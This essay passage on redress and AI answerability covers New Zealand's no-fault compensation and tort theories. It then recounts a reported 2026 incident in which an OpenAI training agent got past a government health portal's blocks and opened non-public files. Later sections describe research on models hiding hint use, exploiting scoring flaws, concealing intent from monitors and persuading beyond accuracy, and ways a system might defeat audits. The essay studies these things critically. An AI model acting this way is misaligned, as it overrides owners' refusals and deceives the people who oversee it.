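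The two experiments are only modest evidence about redress, because an undergraduate with a goal she doesn't like is in a very different position from a patient with a damaged hand. But if people feel fairly treated even when what they say changes nothing, a hospital could make its patients happier by giving each of them an hour with a sympathetic listener, without answering to any of them. Patients' reports of satisfaction are therefore weak evidence that anyone has recognised their standing.

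There are also good reasons to want a say after the main decision is final. A mother can't undo her child's death, but what she tells the hospital might change what it admits, what it does next and what it records. Perhaps people who value a late hearing are often hoping for this kind of change.

### A lawsuit as a way of calling someone to answer

New Zealand's scheme seems hard to improve on if lawsuits exist to move money to people who have suffered losses. On one theory, tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, seems to do roughly that. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman wrote that tort law "is about messes", and that the court's only question is who should clean them up. He defends corrective justice, the view that someone who infringes another person's right has a duty to repair the loss.

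John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think this leaves out the victim's part. Their civil recourse theory holds that a lawsuit is a power that a wronged person has against whoever wronged her. In *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts*, Dougherty and Frick quote the underlying principle that someone whose legal right another person has violated may call on the state to help her enforce it, or make demands of the violator in response. Goldberg and Zipursky partly rely on a kind of social contract, in which people have given up hitting back when wronged and the state owes them a civilised alternative in return.

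Their theory explains why courts wait for the victim to sue. If a careless driver breaks Nip's leg, Tuck can't sue the driver, however indignant he feels, and a judge won't award damages unless Nip chooses to sue.

Arthur Ripstein, who defends a Kantian version of corrective justice, has another explanation. If someone takes your bicycle, it is still yours. A court that orders him to return it or pay for it is giving you back what you already had a right to. Only you can sue because only you can decide what happens to your bicycle.

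Darwall and Darwall (2011), in *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability*, accept that this explains who may sue, but argue that it doesn't explain why the thief has to answer to you. For Kant, having a right means being justified in using force to protect something. So the thief can't complain when you take your bicycle back, but it doesn't follow that he owes you anything more than standing aside. A river system could let Ana withdraw $40,000 from its account whenever it flooded her, without treating her as entitled to any answer from it.

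Darwall and Darwall also disagree with Goldberg and Zipursky, who sometimes describe a lawsuit as a tame form of revenge. Zipursky says that punitive damages let a plaintiff be vindictive if she likes. Darwall and Darwall think revenge belongs in honour cultures, where an insult lowers your status and you restore it by insulting the other person back. Holding someone answerable, by contrast, is "a respectful demand for respect". It treats the wrongdoer as a person who can recognise what he has done. It also binds the person who sues, because she must let the other side challenge her evidence and must rely on rules that apply to her too.

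This version suits Ana better. She would find it hard to get much revenge on a superintelligence, which probably wouldn't feel humiliated by losing a case. She could still make it explain itself, and it could make her explain why she had claimed for twice the barley she had sown. In *Civil Recourse Revisited*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2011) reply to the Darwalls and eleven other commentators, mainly to defend their theory against corrective justice.

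Anyone who accepts civil recourse theory should think New Zealand has taken something from injured people, even if it pays them well. Complaining to the commissioner gives some of it back, because a surgeon may then have to explain himself. But the patient has less control than she would in a lawsuit, since the commissioner decides whether to investigate. She is a little like a crime victim waiting to hear whether there will be a prosecution.

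### The case for just sending the money

A patient whose hand was injured in surgery may feel that philosophers and psychologists exaggerate the importance of being able to make a claim. She needs to pay her mortgage, see a physiotherapist and know that the surgeon won't do it again. If a scheme provides these things promptly, she might happily do without going to court.

The New Zealand research supports her. People seem to want money when they need it. The odds of a compensation claim, rather than only a complaint, were about two-thirds higher for people aged 30 to 64, who are most likely to lose earnings, and three-quarters higher for people left with a permanent disability. When the patient had died, the odds were about an eighth as high. Compensation for a death is mostly limited to funeral expenses unless the dead person was supporting a family, so bereaved relatives often had little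 money to ask for.

Requiring people to claim compensation also fails many of those who need help most. *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) linked compensation claims to hospital records to find out which eligible patients had claimed. Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation* reports that only a small proportion of eligible patients received compensation, and that vulnerable people were the least likely to claim, possibly because they didn't know they could. An automatic payment would have helped these people much more than the authority to claim did.

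Some legal scholars add that civil recourse theory is out of date. It may fit a time when people sued to defend their honour, but modern tort law deals largely with accidents, and on this view compensation and deterrence matter more than mistreatment.

These are good reasons to pay people before they ask and before anyone discusses apologies, but they don't show that money and safety are enough. A quarter of the New Zealanders who complained to the commissioner about an injury had also claimed compensation. Almost all the patients Moore and colleagues interviewed had received money, and they still wanted somebody to listen. Some injured people clearly want more than money even after they receive it, but we can't tell how common this is, because people who needed nothing else might have been unlikely to write a letter or give an interview.

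### What can arrive unasked

Redress has several parts, and a system that acts first can deliver some of them much more completely than others. For the flood, they might divide up like this:

| Part of redress | What the system can do before Ana speaks | What it still needs from her |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for the losses it knows about | Any losses it missed, or a release |
| Care and repair | Keep her safe and arrange help | Permission to work on her land |
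| Safer practice | Change what it does and tell her | Usually nothing |
| Explanation | Send its reasons | Her own questions and her judgement of the answers |
| Apology | Address one to her | Her decision to accept it, refuse it or ignore it |
| Being heard | Make it easy for her to speak | What she wants to say |
| Forgiveness | Behave in a way that deserves it | Her forgiveness |

Money is the easiest part of redress to deliver because it hardly matters who sends it. In New Zealand it comes from a corporation that has done nothing wrong, and the patient can pay her mortgage with it just as well as with money from the surgeon. It does matter who apologises. If the corporation wrote to say it was sorry about her hand, she might think this was kind, but the surgeon still wouldn't have apologised.

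The river system could also tell Ana, without being asked, what it had changed, as most of the American patients wished their hospitals had done. It may have changed very little. If the flood saved a town, the system would presumably do the same again, and it should say so instead of inventing an improvement. But it might have arranged to call her next time, or planned a spillway (a channel to carry the extra water away) so that her field would flood less often.

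The system can also start explaining before she asks, but its explanation can't be complete until she has had a chance to question it. Like the people who wrote to the commissioner, she might want to know whether she could have prevented the damage, perhaps by clearing a ditch in the autumn. The system could tell her in its first message that the ditch had made no difference. That would be a relief if she had been lying awake over it, but if she hadn't thought about the ditch, it would seem odd and might make her start to worry. So the system would do better to offer to answer any questions, including about her own part in the damage.

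It is harder to say what the system should apologise for. Darwall and Darwall note that someone can justifiably infringe another person's right and still leave her with an injury that calls for compensation. Coleman calls such a right "infringed" but not "violated". If flooding the field was justified, the system owes Ana money for her barley but perhaps no apology for the flood, though it could decently say that it regrets what happened to her. It might owe her an apology for something else, such as failing to wake her when there was time. A general apology for everything, sent as a precaution, would suggest that the system hadn't worked out what it had done wrong.

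An apology that comes with $40,000 can also look like part of a deal. American patients who accept a settlement can't sue afterwards, so the same conversation may include an apology, a cheque and a form to sign. Ana should be able to keep the money and reject the apology, or accept the apology and still argue about the money. The system also can't mark its apology as accepted because it is sure she would accept it. She may want to think about it for a year, or never reply.

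People often want to tell somebody something he already knows. A surgeon who has read his patient's notes knows which nerve he cut, but she may still want to tell him what it is like to be unable to button her child's coat. She is holding him to account as well as informing him, and Darwall and Darwall say that attitudes like resentment carry "an implicit R.S.V.P." Being heard is the part that seems most absurd with a superintelligence, because it has probably predicted Ana's complaint and may learn nothing from it, but she may want to hold it to account in the same way.

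A system can reply to that invitation even if it has learned nothing new. It would have to let her finish, respond to what she said instead of what it had expected her to say, and admit any point she got right. If she says that her father taught her to plough in the field, no payment for barley covers that, and the system shouldn't answer with a revised estimate. What she says should also be able to change something, even if only what the system admits or does next time. Otherwise, like the students who spoke too late, she may feel better without having had an answer.

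The patients wanted the doctor who made the mistake to listen to them, not just someone kind. If the river system made the decision, it should listen to Ana, though she might reasonably want a human there as well. In New Zealand, one person injures the patient, another body pays her and a third hears her complaint, but the river system flooded the field, valued the barley, wrote the explanation and would rule on any objection. Even if it were fair, she would have good reason to want an independent person to check the figures, and a lawyer or neighbour to sit with her while she asked about them.

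Ana also has neighbours who may be in her position next year. A court decides a case by rules that apply to everyone and gives its reasons in public, so other people can see what they might claim. If the system settled each flood case by private message, her neighbours wouldn't know whether it paid for drains as well as crops. It could publish its rules and a list of payments without waiting for anyone to demand them, but it would need Ana's permission to publish her name or story.

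She doesn't have to talk to the system that flooded her field. She might take the money, read the reasons and leave it there. The system should still keep the invitation open and not treat two weeks of silence as her final answer, because many people take longer than that to work out what they are angry about.

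## The Medicare portal breach and who answers for an AI agent

Ana's river system explains itself before she is awake, but in 2026 the Australian government waited twelve weeks to hear that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself, had opened files on a government health website without permission. Ministers and members of parliament then demanded an explanation, as Ana might. They directed this demand to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and its staff replied. It is harder to say whether anyone could sensibly have demanded an answer from the agent.

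### From June to September

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but the model accessed non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia about the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

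Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what happened next from emails and text messages the government later released. It uses Australian time, which is probably why it dates the breach to 19 June while most reports give 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the non-public files |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI's staff find the breach while reviewing old training runs |
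| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
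| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a review |
| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and text messages |

OpenAI's staff knew about the breach for about four weeks before they told anyone in Australia. During that time the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

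The government was also slow to pass on the news, taking nine days to get the email to the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to say anything in public unless both sides agreed. He may have had good reasons, since his staff were still checking what the agent had done. But the agency had a complaint about OpenAI's silence, and it now wanted to limit what the company said in public.

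Australia had a claim against OpenAI from June, but nobody there could use it until September. A lack of complaints to the river system, like a drop in claims against a hospital, would therefore be very weak evidence of safety unless the system also told people when it had harmed them.

### What Australia asked for, and what it got

Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he had complained to Altman about the delay and how the company had told the government. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

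OpenAI apologised a few days later. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) covers both the models' access to government websites and the company's poor response. OpenAI also promised the affected agencies technical support and said it would set up an Australian task force with independent experts, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese replied that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came out.

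On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) points out that Altman would have drawn much more attention. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, but had learned that it was better to tell them something, even with partial information. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

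Kwon's explanation is believable, but it doesn't justify the delay, since the company could have sent a two-line warning in August and kept investigating. He more or less conceded this. OpenAI's response to the next incident is a better sign that the apology meant something. When it found that an agent had improperly accessed another system, it told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Admittedly, many Australian politicians were watching the company by then.

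OpenAI's first answers also needed correcting. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles had told the public that the agents' dealings with three other government bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But OpenAI said in its statement that a New South Wales system had returned internal logs and that it was unclear whether some of the Victorian information should have been accessible. Everyone may have honestly reported what they knew at the time, but a government that accepted the first explanation and ended its inquiry would have been left with a mistaken account.

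Albanese announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to report incidents like this, though the reviewers only recommended that the government "consider" requiring it. The government didn't publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so Australians learned what the reviewers wanted to change but not what they had concluded about the breach. Australians could see some of the government's conduct because a minister released nearly 100 pages of correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman asked for it.

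The government also plans a new AI regulator and may create a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence could apply to developers who failed to take reasonable precautions and whose models then did something harmful, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. OpenAI isn't expected to face any consequences for the Medicare breach. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law, but HeadTopics reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

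### Questions, discussion and sanctions

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability in terms of an agent and a forum, which is whoever holds the agent to account. An agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can:

1. request information from the agent about what it did;
2. discuss that information with the agent;
3. impose a sanction on the agent.

Kun's example is Magna Carta, which English barons forced their king to accept in 1215. It let them elect 25 barons to monitor him. If the king or his officials wronged someone, four of the 25 could go to the king, declare the offence and "claim immediate redress". If he refused, the barons could use force. Kun thinks that power is essential, and that there is no accountability without a sanction.

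The committee in Sydney could ask Kwon questions and argue with his answers, so OpenAI met the first two conditions. The third is more doubtful. Kun allows for milder sanctions than armed force, such as publishing the results of an audit, and OpenAI did get bad publicity. The prospect of a new regulator may have worried it too. But if bad publicity is the only penalty, a company that doesn't much mind it is hardly accountable.

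Kun sees accountability mainly as a way to protect people from powerful agents. It is meant to improve those agents' future behaviour, so he adds a further stage in which somebody updates the AI. He quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's observation that people who expect a forum to criticise them often change their policies beforehand. On this view, a river system that corrected its mistakes before Ana complained might show accountability working as it should, but only if it acted early because somebody could still call it to account.

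Kun worries that AI might become powerful enough to evade accountability. A superintelligence that nobody could sanction would not be accountable in his sense, even if it answered questions. Like Job, Ana could still make a legitimate demand of it, but she would have lost the protection Kun describes.

### An agent that would not take no for an answer

Albanese talked about the agent as if it were a person. He said the website's blocks had told it "no" and it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But he complained to Altman, not to the agent. Humans caused the entire delay, so OpenAI was clearly the right party to answer for it. The company was also responsible for running the model without its usual safeguards. It is less clear whether the agent owed Australia anything.

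One view is that it couldn't have, because it lacked second-personal competence, the capacity to make and recognise claims and act on them. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes philosophers who deny that present AI systems are moral agents because they think these systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentions, or can act only in accordance with reasons, not for them. If they are right, resenting the Medicare agent is as misplaced as resenting a tool used in a burglary.

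The breach itself doesn't prove that the agent was unable to understand the refusal as somebody's claim. A burglar who climbs over a locked gate also ignores the owner's refusal, though he can understand that the owner is entitled to keep him out. When a website refuses a request, a program might register only that this route to the answer is closed. A person would usually also understand that the people who run the site want him to stay out and have a right to insist on it. To find out whether an AI system could understand this, we would need to see what it did when ignoring the owner was easy and useful and it had no reason to expect anyone to notice. Even then, it might respect the refusal only because its developers had trained it to stop at refusals.

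Others think a system with a sufficiently complex organisation could have the right capacities. If they are correct, a superintelligence might qualify even though the Medicare agent didn't.

Fenoglio disagrees with both sides. He thinks standing in the practice of giving and asking for reasons is a position that people confer on one another, and that no amount of capability can establish it. Similarly, a chess piece is a bishop because of the rules of chess, not the wood it is made from. When a language model writes "I'm sorry", it produces words that people can interpret and assess, but it takes on no commitment. Only the people around it can take on a commitment, so responsibility stays with them.

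This explains the hearing in Sydney well, since nobody would have been satisfied if Kwon had stayed at home and sent a chatbot to apologise. It also prevents a company from escaping responsibility by blaming its AI. But it seems odd to say that a system's abilities have nothing to do with whether it owes anyone an answer. We don't hold babies to promises, and part of the reason is that they aren't able to understand or keep them, whether or not anyone has invited them into the practice.

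Fenoglio says that if an AI system occupied such a position, others could challenge what it said and impose sanctions on it, and it would bear the consequences if they withdrew its entitlements. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position. So his argument doesn't rule out Ana's demand, though it means she can't establish it just by pointing out how clever the system is.

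Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would support building such institutions. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign because doing so is useful. Societies can assign some of these without the others, so an AI could have duties and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it was conscious.

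Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do a lot of damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. Courts therefore allow people to sue the ship itself, and can seize and sell it if the owner doesn't turn up to defend it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

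A scheme like this could be very useful to Ana if the company that built her river system had gone bankrupt, because she could claim her $40,000 from whatever assets the system held. But when a court sells a ship that hit a pier, the injured party gets money without learning why the ship hit it. The scheme would likewise not get Ana an explanation, and she already has her money. A company could also abuse the arrangement by giving legal personhood to a risky system that owned almost nothing, then telling anyone it harmed to sue the system. In the Medicare case, Australia would have gained little from suing the agent, which had no known assets of value.

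A deeper worry about this approach is that Leibo and colleagues, like Carter, think people's status is socially constructed. If they are right, a community in which superintelligences had most of the influence might stop granting that status to people like Ana. But a society can adopt the practical scheme without accepting the philosophy. Parliament can make an AI system pay its debts while everyone still believes that people's basic standing has a source other than social agreement.

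### What would make the answer the system's own

A superintelligence could itself owe Ana an answer only if it could recognise her demand as a claim and act on it for that reason. No law can give it that ability. If it treated "why did you flood my field?" only as a sign that a customer was unhappy, it would have the wrong sort of reason for replying, even if its reply was excellent.

It would also have to last. Leibo and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that persist, remember past dealings and have something like a fixed address. The Medicare agent was carrying out a task in a training run, and by the time OpenAI found the breach, nearly eight weeks had passed. Even if someone had questioned the same model in September, it might have had no memory of June and could only have offered a guess about why it had acted as it did. If Ana's system is replaced every spring, the new one can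 read its predecessor's files and pay its debts, but it can't very well say "I'm sorry I didn't wake you". (A new government can apologise for an old one, so this may not be fatal, but it needs an institution that continues between them.)

Finally, the system would need to be bound by what it said. Suppose it promises to phone Ana before the next flood. People could give this promise some weight by having a human board take control of the sluice gates away from the system for a month if it broke the promise without a good excuse. A superintelligence might be able to resist the board, but until it did, the system itself would be answerable for the promise, and Ana would have somewhere to complain if it didn't call.

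None of this should excuse the company. A patient can demand an explanation from the surgeon who cut the wrong nerve and another from the hospital that let him operate while exhausted. If the river system became answerable to Ana, its developers would still have to answer for how they trained it.

At present, the law directs people's questions to the humans who use AI. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about her, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the deployer (the organisation that used the system), not on the developer or the AI. The right covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, such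 as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure such as the water supply, so Ana would probably have no such right against her river's managers. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The right to an explanation applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so it will probably be of little use before then.

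### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the river system does owe Ana an answer, and tells her that it chose her field because it was the lowest. Her field could be the lowest, and the system could still have chosen it for another reason, such as that she never complains.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

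Some hints presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. An agent like the one in the Medicare case might therefore give a tidy account of how it worked out a figure and omit that it took the figure from a file it had no right to open.

Rewording a question can also change the reasons a model gives. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports tests using pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes said yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This after-the-fact justification appeared in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. However, the same version of Claude often failed to mention the hints,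 so a model that doesn't contradict itself may still leave out what influenced it.

Training also changes what models say about their reasons, but not always for the better. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct answers at first made it more likely to mention the hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let the models earn points without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

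In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to catch this sort of cheating. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the first model's actions. So stated reasons can be very informative even when they are incomplete. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

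In Ana's valley, if the developers trained the system on farmers' reactions to its explanations, it would learn to give explanations that farmers didn't object to. The easiest way might be to stop choosing fields unfairly, but it might also be to leave out why it chose them.

These experiments used models now well out of date, and a superintelligence might know its own workings far better. Some evidence suggests that models can already detect a little of what goes on inside them. Jack Lindsey, another researcher at Anthropic, artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models he tested in 2025 noticed about 20% of the time. Fenoglio replies that even reliable self-reports would not make a system answerable for what it reports. That seems right, but such reports would make its answers much more useful.

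People aren't very good at explaining their own choices either. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. We still ask one another for reasons, partly because we have some idea of where people's explanations go wrong. If a water official says he flooded Ana's field because it was the lowest, and his brother owns the field next door, she knows to ask whether he was protecting his brother's field. She may have no idea what could bias a superintelligence's decision, so she may not know what to ask it.

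### A reply that always convinces

Even a system that knew its real reasons perfectly could choose not to give them. Ana would then have to judge its answer herself, and she might be outmatched. In a June preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

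*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggests that we shouldn't take this persuasiveness as a sign of honesty. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

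Ana can normally learn something from the fact that an explanation convinces her. Suppose she starts by thinking that there is an even chance that an official has told her his real reasons. If he has, there is a 90% chance that he will convince her. If he hasn't, he might contradict himself or look shifty, and his chance of convincing her is only 30%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that his reasons are real, given that she is convinced, is

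*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is her starting probability, *t* is his chance of convincing her with real reasons and *f* is his chance of convincing her with false ones. With these numbers, it comes to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If he fails to convince her, the probability falls to 12.5%.

Now suppose that a superintelligence would convince her 90% of the time whether its reasons were real or not. If she is convinced, the probability that the reasons are real is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%, which is where she started. It is still 50% if she isn't convinced. The reply may be honest, and she may feel much surer after reading it, but she has no more reason than before to think it is true.

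She can't solve this by deciding to be harder to convince. If she rejects everything the system says, she will reject good explanations along with bad ones and learn nothing about which are which. If a speaker can produce any judgement it chooses in a listener, it is really responding to itself when it responds to her judgement. This damages answerability in a way that paying early does not.

This can happen without the system lying. It might tell Ana only the three facts about the flood, out of twenty, that will satisfy her. A human official with a good press office does the same, but without a detailed model of Ana.

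### Checks that do not depend on being convinced

To judge the reply, Ana needs evidence that would be different if the stated reasons were false. In the Medicare case, after OpenAI's email, staff at Services Australia checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what the company had described. Those logs were useful because OpenAI hadn't written them. Similarly, Ana would do better to check the system's account against a neighbour's river gauge than to read a more eloquent version of the account.

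An inspector could also rerun the decision with one thing changed. Researchers did this in the hint experiments, where they learned what had influenced the models by checking whether the answer changed. If the system's stated reason for choosing Ana's field is that it was the lowest, the inspector could give a copy of the system the same river and fields but a different list of owners. If the copy floods the field next door instead, Ana has evidence that ownership affected the choice, whatever explanation the system gave. This test only works if the copy can't tell it is being tested, and a superintelligence might be very hard to fool.

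Kun describes a related method that researchers have long used to detect discrimination. Two people who are alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and the researchers compare how he treats them. In the valley, auditors could compare farmers who suffered similar losses but differ in how readily they complain. This would show whether the system was paying shy farmers less, even if they were all satisfied with its explanation.

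It would help if the auditors saw the figures before they heard from the system, or never talked to it at all. A panel that talked with it for a week might be convinced, but Ana would be no better off. The panel could ask the system for short, checkable written claims, such as how high the water would have risen in the town if the gates had stayed shut, and have engineers who had never talked to it check them.

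The engineers may need help from other AI systems, since nobody can read millions of simulations. OpenAI used its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach, which was sensible given the amount. But models closely related to the river system might have the same blind spots, or might side with it. A checker from a rival developer, rewarded for finding mistakes, would be more useful to Ana, provided it had to point to something a person could verify. Otherwise she would have to choose between two very persuasive systems without being able to check either.

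All these checks need some evidence that the system doesn't control. Kun compares deceptive AI to Descartes' evil demon, which could make the whole world appear different from how it is. A river manager would need far less power to defeat Ana's checks. It might only need to run the gauges, store the logs and recommend the engineers. The people of the valley would therefore be wise to keep a few gauges that somebody reads by hand, even if the system's own are much more accurate. They would have to do this before the flood, while they could still be sure of the readings.
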